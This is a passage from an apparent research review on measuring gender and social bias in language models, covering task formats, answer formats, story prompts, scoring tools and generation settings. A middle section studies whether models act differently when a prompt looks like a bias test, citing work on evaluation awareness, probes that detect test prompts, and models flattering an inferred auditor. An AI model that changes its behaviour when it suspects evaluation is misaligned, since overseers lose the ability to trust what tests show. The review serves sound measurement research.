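The effect of the task depends on the language, which statisticians call an interaction. Using the midpoint of each range, switching from completions to stories lowers the English stereotype score by about 0.4 but makes no consistent difference in Chinese. So no single correction could convert a completion score into a story score in every language. After setting aside the variation that other factors explained, the interaction accounted for an estimated 28% of the remaining variation in stereotype scores and 50% in skew. On the same measure, the choice of model accounted for 11%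 in skew. *StereoTales* also found that many associations appeared in only a few languages.

Grammar may explain some of this. French marks gender on many nouns and adjectives, so a French story can't easily leave it out. Feng and colleagues deleted names and direct gender terms from the texts, then trained a program to tell from the rest whether the main character was a woman or a man. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score after the deletions fell from 0.999 to 0.634 on English stories, but only from 0.998 to 0.994 on French ones. The French word for an occupation can also suggest a gender in the prompt itself. A masculine noun such as *avocat* (lawyer) could contribute to the male skew in French stories, but it wouldn't explain why women predominated in French news.

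### Characters without a gender

Story and news tasks could get lower stereotype scores than the completion task even if the model's preference between women and men were the same. Feng and colleagues calculate the score from the shares of all texts that are about women and about men, and the total includes texts in which the main character's gender is unclear. The completion task has no such texts because the model must choose a label. Suppose a model writes 50 news items about nurses, of which 20 are about women, 5 about men and 25 about someone whose gender is not given. The stereotype score is 20/50 − 5/50, or 0.30. Among only the 25 items that give a gender, it is 20/25 − 5/25, or 0.60.

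To check whether unlabelled characters explained the pattern, the researchers repeated their analysis with only the texts labelled male or female. The effect of the task still depended on the language, so unlabelled characters can't explain the whole pattern. But the paper doesn't give recalculated scores for each task, so we can't tell how much of the English difference between completions and stories would remain.

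A rough calculation suggests that much of the difference between tasks would remain if characters with no gender label were excluded. For unlabelled characters alone to reduce a score from 0.65 to 0.25, about 62% of the stories would have to lack a gender label, but Feng and colleagues report that missing labels mainly affected news. Even in the English news items, women led by more than 60 percentage points, so at least 60% of the characters had a gender label. If the unlabelled characters were spread evenly across occupations, excluding them would multiply the stereotype score by at most 1.67, so a score near zero would stay near zero.

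The automatic labels also contain errors. In a check with 116 readers, the automatic labels matched the readers' labels in 91% of English cases, 83% of French cases and 82% of Chinese cases. Randomly mislabelling women as men or men as women would pull scores towards zero, so comparisons between languages are less certain than comparisons between tasks in English.

### The same questions with different answer formats

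Another way to study the effect of a task is to keep the questions the same and change how the model can answer. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 360 gender questions from *BBQ* and three small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models chose from a list, rated their agreement with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math", or answered in their own words. Half of the passages contained too little information to answer. These are the bias scores for that half, in percentage points:

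| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement scale | Free answer | "Unknown" in multiple choice | "Unknown" in free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% |

Mistral was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free answers. Gemma went from least to most biased, so the ranking reversed.

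Mistral's *BBQ* score fell in free answers because it almost never picked a person, not because its choices became less stereotyped. Dividing the score in the table by the share of answers that pick a person shows how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. For Mistral, this lean is 16.4/36.5, or 0.45, in multiple choice and 1.4/2.5, or 0.56, in free answers, though the second figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 90 of its 3,600 free answers. Gemma's lean fell from 0.51 to 0.27, but it picked a person more often in free answers, which kept its overall score high.

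Part of the difference may come from scoring. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, sorted the free answers into the original categories, and Merzlyakova and colleagues found that it sometimes marked answers "unknown" too readily. They therefore treat the lower free-answer scores as a drop in measured bias, which may not reflect a drop in actual bias.

The agreement scale creates a different problem because the model rates statements about each person separately. Gemma strongly favoured the stereotype in 24.4% of its ratings, but equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled these out, leaving a nearly neutral average of −0.1. The researchers also acknowledge that rating a statement is a different task from choosing between two people, so their design can't fully separate the effect of the answer format from that of the task.

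Even within multiple choice, the order of the options had a large effect. On questions about people described by words such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's score ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 depending only on that order. A study that used a single order could therefore mistake an order effect for a difference between formats.

### From a question to a story

Unlike those formats, *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) has models continue a story. Its story openings are adapted from *BBQ* questions. In one, a man and a woman drop out of graduate school. "One" plans to marry and adopt children, while "the other" has a job offer from an uncle. The model's continuation may make the woman the one who wants a family. GPT-4 then reads the whole story and answers the original *BBQ* question about it.

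Each opening has a version that mentions the man first and a version that mentions the woman first. If a model always makes "one" the person mentioned first, the first version may match the stereotype and the second will contradict it. Jin and colleagues count such a pair as neutral, along with pairs in which neither story makes clear who is who. Their "neutral" stories therefore often do assign the roles, but by order of mention, as happened in 46% of GPT-4o's English pairs.

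The study tested ten models in English and Korean. In every case, more stories matched the stereotypes than contradicted them, by 10 to 18 percentage points in English and 13 to 25 in Korean. The English results for four of the models show how different the two tasks were:

| Model | *BBQ* bias score | Answered "unknown" in *BBQ* | Story bias score | Stories that left the roles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
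| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 37% | 0.12 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 98% | 0.16 | 18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | 43% | 0.16 | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 96% | 0.10 | 39% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on *BBQ* than the two weaker models because they almost always answered "unknown". In the stories, they left the roles open much less often, and all four models' bias scores were much closer together. The scoring formula can't explain this difference, since both scores have the same form. Errors by GPT-4 could contribute, because although it answered 97% of *BBQ* questions correctly, Jin and colleagues warn that it may make more mistakes with longer passages.

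Across the ten models, the published average *BBQ* and story scores are correlated at 0.02 in English and −0.69 in Korean. In Korean, models that did better on the questions tended to write more biased stories. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the true English correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Still, the results don't support using *BBQ* scores to predict which model will write less biased stories.

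### Judging people separately or side by side

A test can ask about one person at a time or ask the model to choose between two. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing bias tests so that each had both forms. For example, a model could answer "Should the school hire Mary?" with yes or no, or choose between Mary and James. The main analysis covered ten open models, usually instructed to reason step by step.

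The researchers measured the gap in preference between two options on a scale from −1 to 1. On *BBQ* gender questions with no correct answer, the average gap was 0.23 when the models chose between two people and about 0.02 when they judged each person separately. In a test about decisions that benefit someone, such as who should get priority, the corresponding gaps were 0.26 and 0.02, but here the models favoured women. When the passage contained enough information to answer, choosing and judging separately gave similar results. This fits the idea, suggested earlier by Bai and colleagues' results, that an association often works as a tie-breaker.

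Judging people separately did not always remove the preference. When asked who was likely to have written a toxic sentence, most models chose the man nearly every time in the side-by-side version. Six of the ten models also had a gap of at least 0.8 between men and women when judging them separately.

The two forms also use different formulas. For separate questions, the score compares the two rates of "yes" answers. If a model recommends Mary 100% of the time and James 90% of the time, the gap is (1.0 − 0.9)/(1.0 + 0.9), or about 0.05. If the same slight preference led the model to choose Mary in every direct comparison, the gap would be 1. With separate questions, a model can also say yes or no to both people, which gives a gap of zero, but a direct comparison forces it to choose one. Part of the difference between the two forms therefore comes from the answers they allow and how those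 answers are scored.

When the side-by-side questions included a "Prefer not to answer" option, the models chose it between 80% and nearly 100% of the time on *BBQ*. The gap fell in nine of the ten models, but this doesn't show that their remaining choices were less biased. The score leaves out neutral answers, and if a model never picks a person for a given prompt, the formula counts its gap there as zero. This must have happened often, since each prompt had 25 answers and almost all of them were neutral. On two other tests, where the models chose the neutral option less often, the gap mostly stayed the same or grew.

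Reasoning also had a large effect. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the average gap on *BBQ* was only 0.09 for side-by-side questions, compared with about 0.04 for separate questions. To see whether this depended on wording, Marcuzzi and colleagues tested three smaller models on 54 prompt variants, which combined three openings, three sets of instructions, three endings and two ways of ordering the parts. Results varied less across the variants when the models reasoned first, especially on side-by-side questions.

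This is useful evidence that the effect of reasoning does not depend on one set of instructions. But all 54 variants left the test question unchanged, because the researchers worried that automatic paraphrasing would introduce new biases. The variants therefore don't show whether the difference between separate and side-by-side questions would persist with reworded scenarios.

### Traits and endings in a story prompt

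Two requests for a story can also be quite different tasks. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* examines 148,082 short stories that five models wrote in words a three-year-old might understand. Some prompts asked only for a story. Others added one, two or six attributes from a list of three endings and 25 traits, such as "caring" and "aggressive".

The study measures the male share of gendered words in a story minus the female share. This is only a rough guide to the main character's gender, since a story about a boy and his grandmother could contain more female words than male ones. Without any added trait, four of the five models had a gap of 0.39 to 0.47 in favour of male words. The smallest model, which also wrote the weakest stories, used male and female words about equally.

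Adding a trait associated with women generally made the stories less male, while adding one associated with men made them more male. In the four larger models, the gap was 0.18 to 0.37 higher with a masculine trait than with a feminine one. These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that any stereotypical trait reduces bias.

Comparisons with the plain prompt are also less reliable than comparisons between traits. Prompts with a trait included the words "about humans", but the plain prompt did not. The plain prompt may have produced more stories about animals, which the model might call "he" more often. This difference in wording could have changed the balance even if the trait had no effect.

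The results for endings are harder to interpret. With a bad ending, 76% of stories were more male than the model's average without a trait. With a happy ending, 49% were more female than that average. The paper compares such figures with 50%, which would mean a clear shift for bad endings and none for happy ones. However, stories without a trait may not split evenly around their average. If 72 of 100 contained only male words and 28 contained only female words, the average gap would be 0.44, and 72% of the stories would already be more male than average. Compared with that split, the bad ending hardly changed anything, while the happy ending made the stories more female. Comparing the average gaps for the two endings directly would avoid this problem.

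### An experiment to separate the explanations

Existing studies usually change several features of a task at once. For example, Feng and colleagues' completion task differs from their story task in length, in the answers it allows and in whether characters can be missing from the count. A crossed experiment would vary these features independently, pairing every kind of task with every kind of permitted answer.

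In the simplest version, a model would either complete a sentence about a worker or write a story about one. Half of the prompts for each task would require the model to state the worker's gender, and the other half would let the model leave it out. Each model would write 50 texts per occupation in each of these four conditions, for a total of 3,600 texts across 18 occupations. The researchers would use about 20 prompt wordings in each condition.

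They would then apply the same formula to all the texts. Suppose earlier studies had found a stereotype score of 0.60 for sentences that required a gender and 0.30 for stories that did not. In these invented results, each row shows what the experiment would find if a single explanation accounted for the whole difference:

| Explanation | Sentence, gender required | Sentence, gender optional | Story, gender required | Story, gender optional |
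|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves differently | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The tasks allow different answers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The earlier studies used different formulas | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Real results would probably be a mixture. If making gender optional lowered the score, the researchers could recalculate it without the neutral outputs. A return to 0.60 would mean the model had the same preference but expressed it less often, as Mistral seems to have done in free answers. If the score stayed at 0.30, the option to omit gender would have changed how often the model chose each gender when it did specify one.

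Human readers would need to check a sample of labels from each condition, because an automated reader may make more mistakes with stories than with single sentences. Requiring the model to state a character's gender could also affect the result by drawing attention to it. To make this less likely, every prompt could ask for the character's age and home town, with gender added to the list only where the design requires it.

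The same design could test the effect of comparison by asking the model to write about a nurse and a surgeon in one text or in two separate texts. Repeating the experiment in French, where grammar makes gender difficult to leave out, would also test the role of neutral outputs. If they explain much of the difference between tasks in English, making gender optional should have a smaller effect in French.

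## Do models respond differently when a prompt looks like a bias test?

Tasks also differ in how clearly they reveal what the researcher is studying. A blank that accepts only "male" or "female" is obviously about gender, while a request for a story about a nurse is not. If models answer more cautiously when a prompt resembles a bias test, obvious tests will make them look fairer than they are in ordinary use. This could explain part of the gap between direct and indirect tests.

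In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) added typical features of a bias test to short English prompts to see whether models responded differently. They tested six open models: Phi-3-small, Mistral-small, Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-13B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each prompt described a person by a physical attribute, such as a moustache, long hair or baldness, because people associate many such attributes with one gender. They compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", counting forms such as "him" and "hers" with the matching pronoun.

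### Four versions of a prompt

The prompts varied in whether they contained an instruction and whether they mentioned gender. These are the four versions for the association task, which asks for the first word that comes to mind:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender not mentioned | "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [attribute] is" | "What word immediately comes to mind when you hear [attribute]? The word is:" |
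| Gender mentioned | "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear [attribute] is" | "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear [attribute]? The pronoun is:" |

In the first of the three other tasks, completion, the model continued the text after "There is a person with [attribute]." In the multiple-choice task, it picked the next word from a list, and in the sentence-completion task, it picked a whole description. The last two tasks make no sense without an instruction, so the evidence about instructions comes only from the association and completion tasks. The completion task had no version that mentioned gender without giving an instruction, so only the association task has all four versions.

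To compare two versions of a prompt, Gao and Kreiss rescaled the three pronoun probabilities to sum to 1 and calculated:

distance = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.70, "she" 0.20 and "they" 0.10 after a prompt that doesn't mention gender, and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 after a prompt that does. The distance is ½ × (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.35), or 0.40. The sum is halved because it counts the same shift twice, once as the 0.40 that "he" lost and once as the 0.40 that "she" and "they" gained. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to different pronouns.

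For most models, the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender had the larger effect, with averages around 0.6, while instructions had a smaller effect that varied more across attributes. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where mentioning gender had almost no effect and instructions had a larger one.

Across the models, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the change in "she" differed between models. "They" usually left gender open. Gao and Kreiss found an explicit gender, as in "They are a woman," in only 1.5% of the continuations they checked.

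### What a distance of 0.5 means

An average distance of 0.5 means that, on average, half of the probability moved from some pronouns to others. Gao and Kreiss write that it means the model's pronoun choice changes in roughly half of the test cases, but a large shift can leave the most likely pronoun the same, and a small one can change it. If "he" falls from 0.95 to 0.45 while "she" rises from 0.03 to 0.28 and "they" from 0.02 to 0.27, the distance is 0.5 and "he" is still the most likely choice. If "he" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "they" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the distance is only 0.02, but the most likely pronoun changes.

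The rescaling creates another problem when a model is unlikely to use any pronoun. A natural next word after "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear strong is" would be "powerful". When the researchers had the models answer the two association prompts without instructions, at least 61% of each model's answers lacked a usable pronoun, and in some cases all of them did. Even if the three pronouns had a combined probability of 1%, the formula would rescale their probabilities to total 100%. A large distance between two such prompts could therefore reflect a change that almost never appears in the model's writing.

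The probabilities also cover only the first word of the answer. Some of the replies in the paper begin "Based on the description provided" and give the person's gender later in the sentence, so these probabilities would not capture it.

### Token probabilities and sampled choices

Gao and Kreiss repeated the comparison with answers the models wrote, taking ten per prompt and shuffling the order of the options. They dropped any condition in which more than 60% of a model's answers had no pronoun, which removed two to five of the 11 conditions per model. The two association conditions without an instruction exceeded this limit for every model, so they left the association task out of the comparison. The pattern across the other three tasks was similar to the one for token probabilities, but the distances were larger.

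They say this happens because a written answer turns a slight preference into a definite choice. Suppose "he" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and "they" rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The distance between the old and new probabilities is 0.10. A model that always writes the most likely word would switch from always writing "he" to always writing "they", a distance of 1. If it instead drew its answers in proportion to the probabilities, a very large sample would give a distance of 0.10.

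With only ten answers per prompt, chance also adds to the distance. If a model is equally likely to write "he" or "they" under both versions, two sets of ten answers will still differ by about 0.18 on average. As with the distance from parity, averaging over many attributes doesn't remove this excess.

Token probabilities are better for detecting a small change in a model's preferences. Sampled answers are closer to what users read, if the researcher collects enough of them and uses realistic settings. Gao and Kreiss also recommend choosing the metric based on what the study is meant to show.

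### Small changes to two earlier benchmarks

Gao and Kreiss then added a mention of gender to two published tests. The first asked models to complete a description of a person. When they added the words "while inferring the described person's gender", all three of the test's bias measures fell in all four models. The measure that reflects how openly a model uses gendered words fell by between 0.22 and 0.65. This is surprising because you would expect a model that followed the added request literally to state a gender more often.

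The second test asks which gender goes with an activity or trait, for instance whether women or men prefer a subject of study. Here Gao and Kreiss put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and left the question itself unchanged. These are the results for one of the two question sets they used, with four sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model:

| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, with heading | Entropy, original | Entropy, with heading |
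|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| XL | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| XXL | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

The scores moved much closer to zero, and one changed sign. But the answers also became less varied, as measured by entropy, which is 1 when a model gives two answers equally often and 0 when it always gives the same one. The XXL model originally gave both answers about equally often and matched them to the stereotypes, but with the heading it gave one much more often. As with the stereotype score, a model that answers "men" to every question in a balanced set scores near zero. The heading clearly changed the models' behaviour, but the lower scores may come more from repetitive answers than from fairer ones.

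*Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that opening sentences meant to influence the models barely changed bias scores (by less than 0.003) when the test compared the probabilities of prewritten continuations.

### Three explanations for the shift

The models may have responded literally to a different request. Asking for "a gendered pronoun" calls for a different kind of answer than asking for "a word", so a change in the answer isn't evidence that the model recognised a test. The multiple-choice prompts differed even more. As the paper prints them, the version that doesn't mention gender offers "He", "She" and three words that aren't personal pronouns, while the version that mentions gender offers "He" and "They". Offering "they" in only one version could by itself produce much of the reported shift in that task.

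A literal reading of the prompt doesn't explain everything, though. "They" isn't an obvious reply to a request for a gendered pronoun, and adding the heading "Gender Bias Test:" doesn't change the question. The published results for each pronoun combine the tasks, so it isn't clear how much the multiple-choice options contributed. Recalculating the results without the multiple-choice task would show whether "they" still gains.

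Another explanation is that the models learned to use "they" from texts about fairness. Many style guides, workplace policies and published bias tests that discuss gender and pronouns recommend "they" for a person whose gender is unknown. A model trained on such texts may use "they" more often whenever a prompt contains similar vocabulary. Training on human preferences could strengthen this tendency if the people who rate answers prefer neutral ones. Gao and Kreiss compare this to image classifiers that identify water birds by the water in the background. A classifier can rely on the water because it appeared with water birds in training, without any understanding of why they appeared together.

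The third explanation is awareness of evaluation, meaning that a model recognises a prompt as a test and answers differently because of it. Gao and Kreiss state that they are not claiming this. They use "testing mode" only to describe a change in behaviour, and they think learned patterns are enough to explain their results.

The explanations have different consequences for prompt design. If the models only took the request literally, researchers need to ask the same question in every condition. If the models learned patterns from fairness material, researchers also need to avoid its vocabulary and format. If models respond to any sign of a test, removing a few familiar words may not be enough.

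### Demand characteristics

Psychologists call features of a study that suggest its purpose demand characteristics. Participants who guess the purpose may try to help the researcher or make a good impression. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found a comparable pattern when language models took personality tests. GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models described themselves in socially desirable terms, and models that were better at identifying the test seemed to do this more.

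Gao and Kreiss suggest adapting some remedies from psychology. Researchers can add filler items (unrelated questions that make the test's purpose harder to guess) or give participants a second task to occupy their attention. They can also use implicit measures, such as reaction times for people or word lists like Bai and colleagues' for models.

Filler items work only if the model receives them in the same conversation as the test questions, and most of the studies covered so far send each prompt in a new conversation. A second task is easier to adapt. The researcher could ask the model to summarize a scene or write a story with a surprise ending, then count the pronouns. Ordinary writing tasks already work somewhat like this, because a request for a bedtime story has an obvious purpose. But a prompt that asks for a character's religion, income and immigration status may look more like a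 test than one that only asks for a story.

### Disguised tests of decisions

More recent studies have compared obvious bias tests with disguised ones, mostly in decisions rather than writing. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. In the transparent version, the appeals were identical except for names that suggested different races or genders. In the disguised version, the people's circumstances also differed, and Lukk balanced these across many prompts so that no group had more persuasive stories. The average difference between racial groups was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one.

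Lukk suggests that models recognise the transparent version and give the fair answer. A simpler possibility is that models split the money equally because identical appeals deserve identical amounts, without recognising that the study is about race.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank sets of four job applications, credit files or emergency patients, with ties allowed. When the four were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equally every time. They did the same in a control where the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not a special response to race.

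The researchers also showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request had been for. One version of the question offered four possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and a "cannot determine" option. The other let the model answer in its own words. The share of requests that the models called a fairness or bias test depended heavily on the version:

| What differed between the four applicants | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
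|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality of the application | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only, with no racial difference | 74% | 5% |

The list itself seems to have prompted many of the "fairness test" answers, since the models chose that option for 74% of requests with no racial difference. The free answers suggest that the disguise worked. They also suggest that the models recognised the format, because near-identical applications looked like a fairness test to them even when only a hobby differed.

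Hiding the purpose did not bring out racial bias here. In the disguised rankings, no difference between groups remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With additional data on hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty against Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking. The estimates for credit and emergency care were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's original appeals, the differences were in the same directions as before but were compatible with zero. At least for these decisions, models can evidently recognise a test without having a bias that the test suppresses.

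*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions against bias worked in plain hiring tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%. Gaps in interview rates reached 12%. The bias favoured women and Black candidates, as *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out, so older stereotypes were not returning once the test was less obvious. A strict limit on how many candidates are accepted also makes small preferences matter more, whether or not the model suspects a test.

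### Claims of recognition without a direct test

Some studies compare models' responses across tasks and infer from the differences that the models recognise bias tests. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the security company Enkrypt AI gave seven models about 45,000 prompts in seven tasks, ordered from more to less obvious tests of bias. They conclude that models suppress stereotypes when a task resembles a known bias test, but they did not measure whether the models recognised any of the tasks.

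Their results support this only in part. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of requests to choose between groups for a position or resource, an obvious bias test, and 1.6% of requests to complete a sentence. This fits the idea that the model recognizes bias tests. But all of its choices between groups followed the stereotype, compared with 57.4% of its sentence completions. Even with refusals included, it gave a stereotyped answer to up to 77% of requests to choose between groups and about 56% of requests to complete a sentence, which doesn't fit that idea.

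*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows that a model can also respond to the kind of person it expects to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 survey questions on which Americans divide by party. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. When the person claimed to be a university researcher who audits AI, the share changed by no more than five percentage points, in no consistent direction.

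Announcing a study therefore had little effect, but the models may already have assumed they were in one. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the person behind an ordinary survey prompt, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The comparison can't show how the models would have answered if they had treated the prompt as part of a normal conversation.

### How to tell whether a model recognises a test

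In other safety evaluations, recent models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes signs of this awareness in both open and proprietary models. It also looked for the awareness inside six models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. The probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six.

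A probe that separates tests from ordinary requests may have learned only what tests look like. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, to distinguish standard test questions from casual user requests. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in a test format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. This error rate fell to 7.2% when the training data included both tests and ordinary requests in each format. The study covers one model and uses the openings of dialogues from an existing test to represent casually worded tests, but it shows how easily a researcher could mistake sensitivity to format for awareness.

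Asking a model whether it recognizes a test is no more straightforward. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another. A model may also recognize a test without changing its answer. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that voiced suspicion of a test behaved much as they otherwise did. A convincing study of bias would have to measure recognition and the change in answers separately, then show that recognition causes the change.

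### Controls that would separate the explanations

To rule out a literal response, the question and answer options must stay the same in every condition. Gao and Kreiss's heading is a good starting point but needs comparisons. A researcher could put "Gender Bias Test:", "Grammar Test:" or "Gender and Society Magazine:" before identical prompts and leave a fourth set without a heading. If "Grammar Test:" had the same effect as "Gender Bias Test:", any sign of a test would be enough to cause it. If the magazine heading had the same effect, the cause would be the mention of gender. An effect that appeared only with "Gender Bias Test:" would be consistent with either learned patterns or awareness of being tested.

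The researcher should also put the headings in front of questions that have nothing to do with people, to check whether the headings change answers of every kind. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* used a similar control and reported that step-by-step reasoning reduced some models' associations about social groups but did not significantly change associations between non-social words.

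It is hard to tell whether a model has recognized a test or is following learned patterns, because any wording that suggests a test may resemble fairness material from training. One solution is to give every prompt the same wording and signal its purpose with an arbitrary code. An opening message could state that requests with an even reference number come from a fairness audit and those with an odd number come from customers. The model would then receive an ordinary request for a story about a nurse, with an even or odd reference number. The researcher would reverse the rule for half of the prompts so that the numbers themselves couldn't explain a difference between the stories.

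Both groups of prompts would contain the same words about fairness, so vocabulary could not cause a difference between their stories. If the audit stories had more male nurses, the model must have combined the number with the rule and changed its writing as a result. With 500 stories in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points in the share of nurses who are women. A positive result would show that a model can use information it is given about a test. To find out whether it identifies a prompt as a test without being told, the researcher would still need to ask it open-ended questions about ordinary story prompts and compare the answers with those for prompts from real users.

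## How generation settings and scoring methods change the result

Two researchers can send a model the same prompt and still report different amounts of bias. Each has to decide how long the texts should be, how randomly the model picks its words, how many texts to collect and whether the model reasons before it writes. They then have to score the texts, usually with a program that makes mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 that several of these choices could change the size of a measured bias, and that some could reverse its direction.

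### Toxicity, sentiment and regard

When a prompt names a group, researchers usually score the texts about each group on measures such as toxicity, sentiment and regard. A toxicity score estimates how offensive, hateful or threatening a text is. Detoxify, a program trained on toxic comments, gives separate scores for categories such as insults, threats and attacks on a person's identity. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) counts a text as toxic if any of these scores is above 0.5. VADER, a common sentiment tool, uses a list of scored words and rules about their context to rate language from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Sheng and colleagues' regard measure concerns how readers see the person described.

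Neutral wording can convey low regard, as in Sheng and colleagues' sentence about a pimp, and negative wording doesn't always convey it. A sentiment tool may rate "The woman survived a brutal attack" as negative because of "brutal" and "attack", but few readers would think worse of the woman. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) mentions two other criticisms of such measures, that the scoring programs may themselves be biased and that the measures don't correlate well with one another.

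### Early results from GPT-2 and GPT-3

Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-2 complete Wikipedia openings from *BOLD* and, separately, short templates such as "The woman is the most". The ratio of toxicity for women to toxicity for men depended on how many tokens GPT-2 added to the prompt:

| New tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia prompts | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
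| Short templates | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

With the Wikipedia prompts, there was almost no difference at 10 tokens but a large one at 50. With the templates, the difference started higher and showed no clear trend. With the Wikipedia prompts, regard for women relative to men fell slowly as the texts grew longer, while sentiment hardly changed.

Part of the rise in the ratio may come from the scoring. Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt together with the completion because the tools handle sentence fragments poorly. With only 10 new tokens, much of the scored text is a Wikipedia opening, which is presumably inoffensive. The opening makes up a smaller share of the text when completions are longer, so the ratio could rise even if GPT-2 were no more toxic at the end of a text than at the start.

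The choice of sentiment tool also affected the result. On the same kind of GPT-2 text, VADER gave a female-to-male sentiment ratio of 1.03, slightly in favour of women, and a small neural network gave 0.94, slightly in favour of men. Both ratios are close to 1, so there was probably little difference. But a researcher who used only one of the tools could have reported a mild bias in either direction.

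The disagreement was much larger for GPT-3. Akyürek and colleagues took five completions per prompt at two temperatures (0.6 and 1.0) and two lengths (10 and 30 tokens). These are the lowest and highest female-to-male ratios across the four combinations:

| Measure and tool | Wikipedia prompts | Short templates |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.60 to 1.83 | 1.22 to 1.88 |
| Toxicity, Perspective API | 0.83 to 0.85 | 1.29 to 1.41 |
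| Sentiment, VADER | 1.19 to 1.27 | 0.98 to 1.07 |
| Sentiment, neural network | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.17 to 1.39 |
| Regard | 1.01 to 1.04 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

With the Wikipedia prompts, at every temperature and length tested, one toxicity tool rated the texts about women at least 60% more toxic than those about men, while the other rated them at least 15% less toxic. The choice of tool therefore affected the result far more than the settings did. With the templates, both tools rated the texts about women as more toxic, but the ratio between the two groups' Detoxify scores varied a lot with the settings.

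Temperature could also reverse a result. GPT-2's ten-token completions were more toxic for women at temperature 1.0 and more toxic for men at 0.6. The ratio between the two was close to 1 at that length, so a small change was enough to reverse the direction. Greedy decoding gave much higher ratios.

### Averages, worst cases and ratios

Some studies look only at the most toxic completion in each batch. When Akyürek and colleagues did this with 20 completions per prompt, toxicity for Hispanic and Latino Americans was 1.32 times that for European Americans. When they included the ten most toxic completions, the ratio fell to 1.05. The ratio between women and men fell from 1.14 for the most toxic completion to 1.03 for the top five.

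A made-up example shows how much the results of such rules can differ. Suppose a model writes 20 texts about women and 20 about men. One text about women scores 0.90 for toxicity and the other 19 score 0.01, while every text about men scores 0.03. The average for women is about 0.055, or 1.8 times the average for men, and the highest score for women is 30 times the highest for men. Without the 0.90 text, the average for women would be only a third of the average for men. A researcher who collected only a random 10 of the texts about women would have an even chance of missing the 0.90 text.

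A worst-case score also depends on the number of texts in the batch. If 2% of a model's texts are offensive, a batch of 5 has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a batch of 25 has about a 40% chance. Two studies that report the most toxic sample are comparable only if they drew the same number of samples.

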